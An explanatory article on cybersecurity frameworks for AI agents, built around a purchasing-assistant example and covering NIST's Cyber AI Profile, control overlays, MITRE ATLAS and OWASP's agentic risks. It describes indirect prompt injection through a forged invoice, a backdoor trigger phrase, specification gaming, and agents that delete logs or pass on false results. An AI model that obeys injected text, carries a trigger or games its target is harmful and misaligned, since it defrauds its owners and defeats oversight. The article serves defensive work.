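# Cybersecurity frameworks for AI systems and AI agents

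## AI agents, their attackers and the kinds of security framework

Cybersecurity frameworks for artificial intelligence (AI) are documents in which governments, standards bodies and security groups set out how organisations should protect AI systems from attack, and how they can use AI in their own defence and withstand attackers who use it. Many extend older frameworks for ordinary computer systems. For example, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is written for organisations that already run a cybersecurity programme, and describes what AI changes. The draft comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce that writes technical guidance and does not regulate companies.

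Much of the newest guidance concerns AI agents, which are systems in which an AI model plans steps and carries them out through tools, with limited human supervision. An agent's mistakes can cause harm directly, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer causes harm only if a person acts on it. Anyone who gains influence over an agent can also use some of the access its owner gave it.

### From model to agent

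At the centre of a current AI system is a model, a program whose behaviour comes from numbers that a computer adjusted during training on large amounts of data, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. A large language model takes in text and produces text. On its own it cannot open a mailbox or keep a record of yesterday's work, so developers build other parts around it:

- prompts, the text that the model receives, including standing instructions from the company that runs it
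- data, both what the developer trained the model on and what the system looks up while it works
- tools, functions that an agent can call to read data or act, such as a mailbox, a database or a payment service
- memory, text that the system saves from earlier tasks and puts before the model again
- the surrounding software, which assembles the prompts, runs the tools, checks permissions and keeps logs.

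Megas and colleagues include models, agents, algorithms, prompts and data among the components to secure, along with their supply chains and the other systems they rely on. They decline to define AI because the field changes too quickly, and their examples range from search engines and expert systems to agents.

Suppose a company gives one of its managers a purchasing assistant. The assistant reads supplier email, looks up invoices in the company's records and can order payments on the manager's authority. She may spend up to €10,000 per purchase.

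The manager asks the agent to pay the invoices due that week. The surrounding software combines the company's standing instructions, her request, a description of each tool and the latest supplier email into one long text for the model. The model produces more text. If this text has the form of a tool call, such as a request to look up an invoice, the software runs the call, adds the result to the text and feeds it all back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a payment order or a closing message to the manager. She may not see any of the steps in between.

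Many products connect agents to tools and data sources through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol. The maker of an accounting program, for example, can write one connector that works with any AI application that supports MCP. This convenience also creates a security risk, because a company can now add a stranger's code to its agent in a few minutes.

NIST describes agents as systems that can automate complex tasks "on behalf of users", and most of their security problems come from acting on users' behalf. For example, a payment service may receive an order that carries a manager's authority, although a model wrote the order based partly on an email from someone outside the company.

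### Who might attack the purchasing assistant

Security specialists commonly classify harm to information by whether it affects confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only authorised people and programs can read the information. Integrity means that nobody changes it without authority. Availability means that anyone with a right to the information can get it when they need it.

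The obvious attacker is a fraudster who wants money. He poses as a supplier, or breaks into a real supplier's mailbox, and sends an invoice that shows his own bank account. The invoice includes a line telling the assistant that the supplier has changed banks and that it should update the record and pay today. He needs only the address suppliers write to, not a password to the company's systems. If the assistant complies, the company loses both the money and the integrity of its records. False invoices are an old fraud that also fools clerks, but wording that works on this assistant may also work at every other company that runs the same model.

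A real supplier might want its competitors' prices, which are in the same records that the assistant consults. If the assistant quotes them in reply to a friendly email, confidentiality is lost even though nobody broke into anything. An employee might want the assistant to get an €18,000 purchase past the manager's limit by splitting it into two orders of €9,000, each of which would pass a check that covers one payment at a time. An extortionist could flood the mailbox with messages until real suppliers go unpaid, which is an attack on availability. More ambitious attackers would tamper with something upstream, such as the model, its training data or a popular connector, to reach many companies at once.

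The assistant can also pay the wrong invoice with no attacker involved, and the company loses the same money. Megas and colleagues mention confident wrong answers alongside leaks and manipulation. But the same failure rate is a bigger problem when there is an attacker. If the assistant mishandles one message in a thousand, the company may well accept that as clerical error. An attacker who sends a thousand messages, each with that same independent chance of success, has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and can then reuse the one that worked.

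### Instructions and data in one stream of text

Programmers protect ordinary software by keeping instructions separate from data. For example, a careful programmer fixes in advance the command that a web shop uses to look up a customer in its database, and the software sends the customer's name separately, as a value. If somebody types a database command into the name field, the database searches for it as a name instead of running it.

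A language model has no such slot. It receives the company's instructions, the manager's request and the supplier's email as a single sequence, and its output depends on the whole sequence. Developers label the parts and train models to give the company's instructions more weight than text from outside. These measures make attacks less likely to succeed but can't guarantee that they fail, because the labels are part of the same sequence and the preference is only a tendency learned in training. Prompt injection is an attack in which a model treats text it is given as an instruction. It is indirect when the text arrives in data the model reads, such as the line in the fraudster's invoice.

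Several common software security methods are much less effective for AI systems. Filters work best when harmful input looks different from harmless input, but the sentence "please use our new account from now on" can be fraud in one email and a routine notice in another. Tests provide less assurance because a model's behaviour varies with context and the same request can produce different results. Flaws are also harder to repair. Megas and colleagues judge them more difficult to identify, verify, diagnose and document than flaws in other computer systems. They also consider some flaws inherent to the model or its training data, which means developers can't fix them by correcting a faulty line of code.

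Defenders therefore rely heavily on older principles that limit what a deceived agent can do. Least privilege means giving a user or program only the access its task needs. The purchasing assistant should not have access to personnel files, and it may need to read invoices but not edit them. A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parts of a system that are trusted to different degrees. The assistant has one where supplier email enters the model's text and another where the model's output reaches the payment service, and both are natural places for a check. Zero trust means checking every request on its merits, even if it comes from inside the network. The payment service would check the payee, the amount and the authority behind each order, including orders from the company's own server.

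None of these principles stops the fraudster. The assistant must read strangers' email and order payments to do its job, so least privilege has to allow both. A false invoice for €9,000 is also under the manager's limit, and the order does come from the assistant. To catch the fraud, the payment service would have to check the order against something the email could not change, such as a bank account that a person had already confirmed.

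### Five kinds of document

Someone at the company trying to secure the assistant will find many publications with "framework" or "standard" in the title. They fall into five kinds, and it helps to know which kind each one is.

An outcome framework lists security results and leaves the means open. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (CSF), which is voluntary and now in version 2.0, is a leading example. A CSF-style outcome would be that the assistant has only the access its task needs. The company can choose how to achieve this, such as with separate accounts, a new payment system or a smaller set of tools. The draft by Megas and colleagues is a "profile" of the CSF, which prioritizes the framework's outcomes for a particular setting, in this case AI.

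A control catalogue is more concrete, listing safeguards that an engineer can install and an auditor can check, such as credentials that expire within minutes or a second person's approval before money goes to a new account. NIST's catalogue, Special Publication 800-53, covers every sort of information system, and few organisations need all of it. They can instead use a control overlay, which is a selection of controls from a general catalogue, adapted to one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* is a project to write overlays for generative assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. Each overlay is meant to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability.

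Threat catalogues name and describe the techniques attackers use, often with real incidents, so that a company can check which of them would work on its own assistant. MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, maintains a catalogue of attacks on AI called ATLAS. An attack can be listed in such a catalogue even if no one has a reliable remedy for it.

A technical standard fixes details so that products work together or can be tested in the same way. These details might include the format of a message, the steps by which a program proves its identity, or the measurements in a test. The MCP specification is a standard of this kind for connections between AI applications and tools. It can define how an assistant requests an invoice from an accounting program, but it does not determine whether the assistant should see that invoice.

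Laws, such as the European Union's AI Act, impose duties on particular parties and set consequences for failing to meet them. They tend to describe the required level of security in general terms, so companies use the other kinds of document to work out how to comply.

These kinds of framework are easy to confuse. A vendor that claims alignment with the CSF is telling customers which results it aims for, not that any particular safeguard is in place, so a buyer who cares about expiring credentials should ask about that control directly. Voluntary frameworks can also become binding. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes how this happens to voluntary commitments: customers write them into contracts and procurement terms, courts and insurers may treat them as the measure of reasonable care, and legislators copy prevailing practice into rules. The firm was writing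 about safety commitments that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026, but a NIST framework could become binding in the same ways.

### NIST's three tasks

Megas and colleagues divide the field into three tasks, which they call *Secure*, *Defend* and *Thwart*. *Secure* means protecting an organisation's AI systems, including the data, infrastructure and suppliers behind them. *Defend* means using AI in the organisation's own cybersecurity, for instance to pick out the serious alerts from a large volume. Some security teams are experimenting with several agents that look for attacks, respond to them and check one another's work. *Thwart* means building resilience against attackers who use AI. Megas and colleagues expect these attacks to be faster, easier to launch and more adaptable.

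For the company with the purchasing assistant, the injected line in the invoice belongs under *Secure*, an AI filter that checks incoming mail for fraud under *Defend*, and a wave of convincing supplier emails that a criminal wrote with a language model under *Thwart*. Even a company with no AI of its own would receive those emails. Barbara Cuthill, who co-wrote the draft, told NIST's news office that "ultimately every organization will have to deal with all three."

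The tasks also overlap. The mail filter is itself an AI system that reads text from strangers, so a company that adopts it for defense has another system to secure. Defenders also learn from criminals' use of AI which of their own systems to strengthen first.

### Two names for the same American projects

An executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), requires US federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", or SI. Under the order's text, as printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, the new term keeps the old one's statutory meaning for now, and agencies need not alter documents they have already issued. The definition in U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)* is broad. It covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations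 or decisions for objectives that people set, so a program that forecasts demand for a product can count as super intelligence. In philosophy and AI research, the word usually means a hypothetical system far more capable than any human.

| Earlier name | Name since autumn 2026 | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber AI Profile | Cyber SI Profile | NIST's application of the CSF to AI |
| Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) | Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS) | NIST's selections from SP 800-53 for different kinds of AI system |
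| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | The NIST centre that works with industry on testing and research |

The centre began as the US AI Safety Institute. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced the reform that turned it into CAISI. Older publications keep their titles, so the December 2025 draft is still called the Cyber AI Profile, while the same project's web page is headed *Cyber SI Profile*. Anyone searching for American guidance has to try both terms.

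Arnold & Porter point out that the order changes no statute and places no obligation on private parties, but it gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November 2026, to propose a new legal definition, which only Congress could enact. After the midterm elections that month, Trump said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, would soon make the term mandatory. Neither the White House nor the commission immediately explained how, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026).

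## How NIST's profile and control overlays turn risks into controls

The Cyber AI Profile helps a company turn general concerns about its AI systems into a list of security outcomes, and the control overlays are meant to turn those outcomes into specific safeguards. Both are unfinished. Megas and colleagues published the profile as a preliminary draft in December 2025, and the only overlay text NIST has released is an outline that covers predictive models but not agents.

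### Six functions and 106 outcomes

The profile borrows its structure from the Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) 2.0, which sorts security work into six functions:

- Govern: setting the organisation's strategy, expectations and policy for cybersecurity risk
- Identify: knowing which systems, data and suppliers it has and what could go wrong with them
- Protect: putting safeguards in place
- Detect: finding attacks
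- Respond: acting on an incident
- Recover: restoring whatever the incident damaged.

Each function is divided into categories, and each category into subcategories. The 106 subcategories are the individual outcomes, and each has a code. For example, PR.AA-05 is the fifth outcome in the Protect function's category for identity, authentication and access control. The codes give a company, its suppliers and its auditors a shared way to refer to each outcome.

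The Cyber AI Profile goes through the 106 outcomes in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and notes what AI changes about each one, if anything. It adds no new outcomes. The people NIST consulted felt strongly that the agency should build on existing practice instead of inventing a separate discipline for AI.

Each outcome has a table row that starts with the CSF's wording, followed by general considerations that apply to more than one focus area. The next three columns, for *Secure*, *Defend* and *Thwart*, each give a proposed priority and considerations specific to that area. The *Defend* column may also list opportunities, meaning ways AI could help achieve the outcome. References throughout the row point to other documents, such as NIST's control catalogue SP 800-53 and MITRE's ATLAS.

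The priorities run from 1 to 3. A company should normally start with outcomes marked 1, which are the most critical for a focus area, and then move to those marked 2. Megas and colleagues call the third level "foundational", meaning important but less urgent, and warn against treating it as low priority. The numbers don't indicate how hard an outcome is to achieve. Megas and colleagues describe the ranking as subjective because it is based on expert judgement and observations in the field, and they expect companies to adjust it.

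### How priorities differ within a row

PR.AA-01 reads: "Identities and credentials for authorized users, services, and hardware are managed by the organization". In an ordinary company, this means keeping track of staff accounts, servers and laptops. The profile's general consideration is to give AI systems unique, traceable identities and credentials.

The outcome has priority 1 under *Secure* because an AI system may need its own account to work with other systems, and the organisation must be able to trace the system's actions back to it. Suppose the purchasing assistant logs in with the manager's password. The payment log then lists every order under her name, including the ones the assistant placed. If the assistant has a separate account, the company can tell its orders from hers and suspend it without locking her out.

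*Thwart* also has priority 1 here, but for a different reason. Megas and colleagues expect AI to make it easier for attackers to get credentials, so they think existing practices matter more but see no need for new ones. *Defend* has priority 2. That column covers the identities of agents that a security team uses. In it, Megas and colleagues suggest that AI might spot suspicious logins that fixed rules miss.

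The table shows how much the priorities vary.

| Outcome | Secure | Defend | Thwart |
|---|---|---|---|
| PR.AA-01: manage identities and credentials | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| PR.AA-03: authenticate users, services and hardware | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| PR.AA-05: limit and review access permissions | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| PR.AT-01: train all staff in security | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GV.RM-02: set and maintain risk tolerance | 2 | 2 | 1 |
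| GV.OC-03: manage legal and contractual duties | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| ID.IM-04: maintain incident response plans | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Megas and colleagues recommend actions even for items rated 3. For ID.IM-04, for example, they advise companies to plan how to cut off a model's access to data and tools during an incident and how to restore an earlier version of the model afterwards.

The row for GV.OC-03, on legal duties, has the widest spread of priorities. Only the considerations are supposed to affect a priority, but the *Defend* column also lists opportunities for AI to help with compliance, such as summarising requirements and correcting violations in real time. Readers may assume that these opportunities explain the priority of 1, and NIST later acknowledged the possible confusion.

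PR.AA-05 matters most for the purchasing assistant. It begins "Access permissions, entitlements, and authorizations are defined in a policy, managed, enforced, and reviewed", and it also requires least privilege and separation of duties, which means dividing a sensitive task so that no one person or program can complete it alone. Megas and colleagues advise giving AI systems permissions and policies separate from those for other things on the network, and giving agents only the access their role requires. They rate the outcome 1 under *Secure* because existing access policies may not fit AI systems, which can interact in complex and unpredictable ways.

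Some advice is in a column that the people who need it may not read. For PR.AA-03, the *Secure* column contains only the stock phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply". The recommendation to treat AI agents as cautiously as privileged users, such as system administrators, is under *Defend*, as is the recommendation in PR.AA-05 to review agents' privileges periodically. Both would suit a purchasing assistant as well as a security agent, but a company that uses no AI in its cyber defence could reasonably skip the *Defend* column and miss them.

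### What an overlay adds

The row for PR.AA-05 lists twelve controls from SP 800-53. Megas and colleagues copied the list from NIST's general mapping between the CSF and SP 800-53, so it includes controls for wireless networks and mobile devices, which have little to do with the purchasing assistant. The row shows a company which controls relate to access permissions, but not which matter most for an agent or how to adapt them.

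NIST explains in its answers to common questions that the writers of an overlay can modify the controls they select, add guidance and fill in values that the catalogue leaves open, such as how often to run a scan. Using an overlay is voluntary. NIST (2025) announced the overlay project in August 2025 with a concept paper that proposed five overlays, two of them for agents.

The purchasing assistant would come under the single-agent overlay. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes a multi-agent system as one in which several agents coordinate their actions. If the company added a second agent to negotiate prices and a third to approve invoices, it would need the multi-agent overlay.

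The outline for predictive AI, which NIST (2026) circulated in January, shows how the agency builds an overlay. NIST starts from its own catalogue of attacks on AI and matches the attacks to SP 800-53 controls. It then identifies the controls that an organisation should already have, and tailors its selection to particular uses. The outline covers two uses, a model that predicts when machines will fail and a model that screens job applications. Like the purchasing assistant, the screening model takes input written by strangers.

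Each entry names a control and lists the attacks it addresses, the stages of the model's life when it applies, any assumptions, and the changes for AI. The entry for AC-06, the catalogue's control on least privilege, extends it to "non-human identities" such as AI agents. NIST suggests separate, unshared identities for the programs that train, run and monitor a model, with access only to specific data, model files and computing resources. This guidance is useful, but it mostly concerns access to the model. An overlay for agents would also have to cover the systems the model can reach, such as the payment service.

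The outline works through eleven sample controls and doesn't change the wording of any of them. For ten, NIST only adds explanatory text. For the other, on vulnerability scanning, it also specifies when to scan: at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals based on risk. Six of the eleven are outside the "moderate baseline", the set of controls NIST recommends for systems whose failure would cause serious but not catastrophic harm. So far, an overlay looks like a set of instructions for applying existing controls to AI systems, plus some controls that many organisations would not otherwise have adopted.

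NIST assumes that organisations using an overlay have already implemented the moderate baseline. A small company without that baseline would therefore be refining controls it doesn't have. NIST asked reviewers whether this assumption was sensible and whether AI requires controls that are missing from SP 800-53. The second question will be harder to avoid for agents than for predictive models, but NIST put agents last in its planned order of five volumes.

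The schedule has slipped. NIST first hoped to issue a public draft of one overlay early in the US fiscal year that began in October 2025. By January 2026 it was aiming for April to June, and planned to finish the whole series in 2027 if it had the resources. NIST last updated its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, on 20 October 2026, when the outline was still the only overlay text available.

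### Illustration: from a false invoice to an audit check

No agent overlay is available, so this example illustrates how NIST's profile and control overlays could be used together, but it is not NIST guidance. The risk is that a fraudster's email leads the purchasing assistant to replace a supplier's bank account in the company's records and then pay the new account.

1. **Outcome.** The company starts with PR.AA-05. The assistant's job is to read invoices and order payments. Deciding which bank account belongs to a supplier is a separate duty, and whoever controls both can send money anywhere.
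2. **Control.** Three of the twelve controls in that row fit the problem: AC-06 on least privilege, AC-05 on separation of duties, and AC-03, which requires the system to enforce the permissions that the company has approved.
3. **Adaptation.** The company gives the assistant its own account, with permission to read supplier records and order payments but not to edit bank details. The payment service takes the account number from the supplier record and ignores any number in the assistant's order. To change a record, one employee enters the new number and another confirms it by phoning the supplier on a number the company already had.
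4. **Check.** An auditor compares the assistant's actual permissions with a written list of its duties. Then, in a test copy of the system, she uses the assistant's credentials to try to change a supplier's bank details and to pay an account that is not on file. Both attempts should fail and appear in the log under the assistant's name. She also takes a sample of recent changes to bank details and confirms that two employees handled each one.

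For this check, the auditor tests the accounting program and the payment service directly and doesn't need to send the assistant any deceptive emails. The result is more dependable than a test of the model, which may ignore a fraudulent instruction one day and follow it the next. If the assistant's account has no permission to edit bank details, any edit it attempts will fail, however an email is worded.

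Even if the check finds no problem, the assistant might have another route to the records, such as a connector that logs in with an administrator's account. The auditor would have to look for every such route, which is one reason to keep an inventory of an agent's tools. The control also doesn't protect against a dishonest supplier who sends a false invoice and asks for payment to its usual account. To catch that, the company would have to compare invoices with what it ordered and received.

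Choosing the controls also took judgement. Another auditor might have started from SI-10, the catalogue's control on validating input, and concentrated on filtering the email. SI-10 is on NIST's list of candidates for the predictive overlay, so this would be defensible, but it would give a weaker safeguard here because a fraudulent notice of new bank details can look just like a real one. A good agent overlay would help companies make such choices consistently.

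### Where should agents go in the profile?

Before releasing the draft, NIST published a concept paper in February 2025, held a workshop in April and ran three public working sessions in August and September, one for each focus area. A second workshop followed in January 2026, and the comment period closed at the end of that month. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill et al., 2026) lists governance, the need for consistent terms and the profile's stability over time among the second workshop's main themes.

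NIST received more than 1,400 comments on the draft. Many concerned agents, and the commenters wanted different things. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) for a working session on 5 May set out three options:

- add a separate section on the security of agents
- emphasise agents throughout the profile, in each focus area
- add material on agents only to selected subcategories, where they make the most difference.

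NIST prefers the third option, which keeps the profile structure that commenters liked and puts the advice about agents next to the outcome it supports. Someone working on access permissions, for example, would find the relevant advice there. NIST wants the profile to stay neutral between technologies and thinks the second option would give agents too much weight compared with other kinds of AI. It also thinks a separate section would make it harder for readers to connect the advice with the rest of the profile and apply it.

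There is a reasonable case for a separate section on agents, because attacks on them span the CSF's categories. To deal with the false invoice, a company needs to know which tools the assistant has, restrict its permissions, log its actions and be able to shut it off. These tasks belong to four functions. NIST's list of agent topics for the session has thirty entries spread over all six functions. Under the third option, a company deploying its first agent would have to collect these topics from six long tables and work out how they fit together. A separate section could follow an attack from start to finish.

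NIST's objection is also less convincing because NIST preferred a separate section for the AI supply chain in its *Discussion Essay* (2026) for the next session, a week later. Supply chain risks are spread across the profile too, so it's not obvious why a separate section would help readers with that subject but hinder them with the other.

If NIST emphasises agents only in selected subcategories, it might choose the wrong ones. The December draft already has gaps of this kind, such as the advice on privileged users that appears only under *Defend*. Considering agents in every subcategory of each focus area would probably catch such gaps, but it would also make the profile longer and more repetitive. Some outcomes, such as controlling physical access to buildings, hardly change when a company adopts an agent.

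The third option seems right for the tables, but it would work better with a short guide for readers deploying an agent. NIST plans to release the final profile as an Excel workbook as well as a PDF, which could help because the proposed layouts let readers filter by focus area and CSF element. Another column marking the material on agents would let a company find all of it in a few seconds.

NIST gave three similar options for zero trust: leave the subject to its existing publications, add a brief section, or add material to selected subcategories. Leaving it out would avoid repetition, since a NIST guide already maps zero trust to the CSF. A brief section would provide context without many changes elsewhere. But commenters had asked for more on trust boundaries between AI components and on just-in-time access, where a user or program receives a permission only when it is needed. NIST again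 prefers the third option, because it would tie zero trust principles to specific outcomes. For example, the purchasing assistant might receive permission to order payments only while it is processing a batch of approved invoices.

### Should the profile have priorities at all?

Commenters also criticized the priorities. They found the levels unclear and wanted to know how NIST had assigned them and why the same outcome could rank differently in different focus areas. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) for the session on 28 April offered four options: clarify the three levels, add a fourth level for things to do first, drop the priorities, or replace them with a measure of how much AI changes each outcome.

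NIST would prefer to drop the priority rankings from its profile. Hospitals, shops and power companies use AI differently and answer to different regulators, so a single ranking can't suit them all. A company that combines this profile with another might find that the same outcome is ranked differently in each. AI also changes so quickly that the ranking could soon be out of date. Finally, NIST worries that a security manager may struggle to get money for something her company urgently needs if the profile gives it the lowest priority.

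But without priorities, a company faces 106 outcomes in three focus areas with no suggested order. Large companies have specialists who can work one out, but a smaller company, which may have one person responsible for security, would lose the quickest way to find out where to start. Measuring how much AI changes each outcome might be a good compromise. A hospital and a shop may disagree about what is urgent, but they could more easily agree that AI changes identity management a lot and server room locks very little.

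A related dispute is over the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply", which Megas and colleagues used where they found nothing specific to AI. This is sometimes fair, as in NIST's example that encrypting a model's stored weights, the numbers it learned in training, is no different from encrypting other stored data. Critics replied that nobody agrees on what the standard practices are, and that the phrase can hide real differences, such as the risk of attacks through prompts.

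NIST's preferred replacement, "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified", is more modest because it reports only what NIST found. However, NIST's preferred definition of that phrase would still describe readers' existing security programme as sufficient. An alternative definition would have included a reminder to make sure that existing safeguards cover AI components, their integrations and their "output and action channels". That reminder would be valuable for agents, because a company might have an excellent process for reviewing staff permissions and never think to include an AI assistant's account.

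None of these priorities is final. Collins (2025), in *NIST Releases Draft AI Cybersecurity Framework for Public Comment*, reported that NIST planned to publish the next version, the initial public draft, in 2026. In mid-November 2026, NIST still listed the project's status as "Reviewing Comments". For now, companies that want to use the profile have to work from the December 2025 draft, in which Megas and colleagues warned that significant changes were possible.

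## How threat catalogues and security agencies describe attacks on AI

A company has to know which attacks to expect before it can choose controls for its purchasing assistant, and three public catalogues can help. NIST sorts attacks by their technical properties, MITRE sorts them by the steps an attacker takes, and the security group OWASP groups them under the risks it considers most critical for agents. This section uses the earlier example of the fraudster whose email leads the assistant to pay money into his bank account.

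### NIST's classification of attacks

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, classify each attack by five properties:

- the type of system, which is either predictive or generative
- the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, such as training or deployment
- the attacker's goal
- what the attacker can control or get access to
- what the attacker knows about the system.

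The NIST AI 100-2 report has an index that groups attacks mainly by goal and numbers each one. For generative AI, an attacker may want to damage availability, integrity or privacy, or to misuse the model. Supply chain attacks have their own heading.

The forged email is an attack on the integrity of a generative system that is already in use. The fraudster controls some of the text the assistant reads, but has no access to the model and needs to know little about it. His technique is indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015). The index also lists it under availability and privacy, because a similar email could stop the assistant from working or make it leak a competitor's prices.

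These distinctions help testers describe an attack to developers concisely, for example as an integrity attack by someone with no knowledge of the model. But most of the scheme concerns how an attacker influences a model, and much of the damage from an agent depends on what happens after that. Vassilev and colleagues give agent security less than a page in a report of more than a hundred pages. They also leave out failures with no attacker, such as ordinary inaccuracy.

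### MITRE's record of how attackers proceed

MITRE modelled its ATLAS catalogue on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. A tactic is what the attacker wants to achieve at one step, and a technique is a way to achieve it. The 2026.07 edition of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has sixteen tactics, most of which have a counterpart in ATT&CK. Labels show which kinds of system, including agents, a technique applies to.

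In ATLAS, the forged email comes midway through a longer attack. The fraudster learns that the company uses an assistant for invoices (Reconnaissance) and registers a web address resembling the supplier's (Resource Development). If he can work out which model the assistant runs on, he may test several wordings on a copy (AI Attack Staging). His email then gets him into the system (Initial Access), and the payment is the Impact. MITRE's definition of Impact includes tampering with business processes that still "look fine", which fits a diverted payment.

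Setting out the steps of an attack gives defenders several chances to stop it. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026), a research centre at MITRE, mapped attack patterns for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can complete tasks without continuous supervision, to ATLAS and looked for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. For the purchasing assistant, the chokepoint is probably the supplier's bank account on file.

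Some of MITRE's tactics fit attacks on agents badly. MITRE defines Execution as running malicious code, but the fraudster supplied only a sentence in English. Privilege Escalation means gaining higher permissions, which he didn't need because the assistant could already do everything he wanted.

Each technique also has a maturity level, which reflects the evidence for its use, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). The first level, "Feasible", covers techniques that have worked in research, and the other two are "Demonstrated" and "Realized". For example, MITRE rates collecting public AI models and data as Realized, but mining journal articles for details of a victim's system as only Feasible. A small company could reasonably begin with the Realized techniques. However, the levels reflect what people have seen and reported, and a company that loses money to a forged email may prefer not to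 disclose it.

MITRE's ATLAS catalogue is growing quickly. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that one project with companies such as Microsoft and JPMorganChase contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. MITRE now updates the catalogue monthly, so a company that bases a risk assessment on it should record which edition it used.

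### OWASP's ten risks for agents

OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common flaws in web software, released the 2026 edition of its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. It is the shortest of the three catalogues and the only one entirely about agents. OWASP (2025) tied several entries to real incidents. Its example of the top risk, Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01), is EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made an AI assistant leak data.

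The forged email is also a case of ASI01, which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises as malicious content that changes an agent's objectives or decisions. ASI02 (Tool Misuse and Exploitation) applies because the assistant used a legitimate payment tool in a harmful way, and ASI03 (Identity and Privilege Abuse) applies because it did so with access that came from the manager. If the assistant had instead persuaded the manager to approve the payment herself, the company might add ASI09 (Human-Agent Trust Exploitation), which is listed in FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*.

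The entries overlap, so two analysts could correctly file the same email under different ones. The list is therefore more useful for prompting questions in a design review than for counting incidents.

| Catalogue | The forged email | Delegated authority | Messages between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-2 | Indirect prompt injection against integrity | No entry of its own in the index | No entry of its own in the index |
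| MITRE ATLAS | A sequence from Reconnaissance to Impact | A remark that agents often have more permissions than ordinary users | Lateral Movement, if an attack passes from one agent to another |
| OWASP list | ASI01, with ASI02 and ASI03 | ASI03, on identity and privileges | ASI07, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication |

Delegation, the passing of limited authority from one party to another, fits poorly into all three catalogues. The manager delegated the power to order payments, and the fraudster benefited. Security specialists call the assistant here a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that is tricked into using it for someone who lacks that authority. The closest entry is OWASP's ASI03, which TechRepublic describes as agents reusing, escalating or leaking credentials or access. But the assistant may have done none of these. It used its own account, within its spending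 limit, for a payment that nobody with authority wanted. To see what went wrong, the company has to write its own record of who may ask the assistant for what.

Messages between agents are even harder to classify. Suppose the company adds an agent that approves invoices, and the deceived assistant tells it that the new bank details are confirmed. An analyst using NIST's index could call this another indirect prompt injection, but that label would hide that the text came from a trusted agent rather than an outside source. ASI07 is a better match by name, but securing the connection would not help, because the assistant really did send the false message and nobody altered it on the way.

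### Harm with and without an attacker

All three catalogues mostly describe deliberate attacks. In January 2026, the NIST centre then called CAISI asked for advice on a wider range of problems. NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* lists three sources of risk that arise when software acts on a model's output.

The familiar source is hostile data, such as the forged email. A second is an insecure model. For example, someone might have tampered with the model's training so that it approves any invoice containing a certain phrase. Every email could be honest until the attacker uses that phrase, and the company's tests would probably not include it. The third source is a sound model that does harm with no attacker involved. If told to minimize the number of overdue invoices, the assistant might pay disputed ones without checking them. Researchers call this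 specification gaming, where a system meets the target as written but defeats its purpose.

The boundaries between the groups are not exact. NIST's formal notice, *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), counts poisoned training data as an attack through data and treats deliberately planted backdoors as the second group. The announcement four days later put poisoning under insecure models. For the company, the classification matters less than the choice of defences. It can filter hostile emails and ask where a model came from before buying it, but neither stops a sound model from pursuing a badly chosen target. Spending limits and a way to reverse payments help in all three cases.

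NIST limited the request to agents that can make lasting changes outside their own system, and excluded the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks. It asked what threats are unique to groups of agents and whether some existing security practices might be inappropriate for agents. NIST gave respondents short of time a list of nine questions to answer first, which included the question about existing practices but not the one about groups of agents.

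### Five classes of risk from the Five Eyes agencies

In May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) published joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). It groups risks by what can go wrong in an organisation's own arrangements, whether or not anyone attacks, and illustrates each class with a scenario:

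- Privilege: an agent has more access than it needs. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only at launch. An attacker who takes over a minor tool connected to the agent can then change contracts and approve payments.
- Design and configuration: the organisation sets the system up insecurely. A customer support agent relies on permission checks from start-up instead of checking each request. An attacker who controls a scheduling component uses those old decisions to reach account functions, and then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.
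- Behaviour: an agent acts in a way its owner did not intend. An insider asks a software update agent to install a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes them.
- Structure: the connections between agents and tools spread a failure. One agent passes on a made-up result and the next accepts it as true.
- Accountability: nobody can establish what caused an action. Several agents share the work of approving a payment, and the company can't tell from their scattered logs which one made the mistake.

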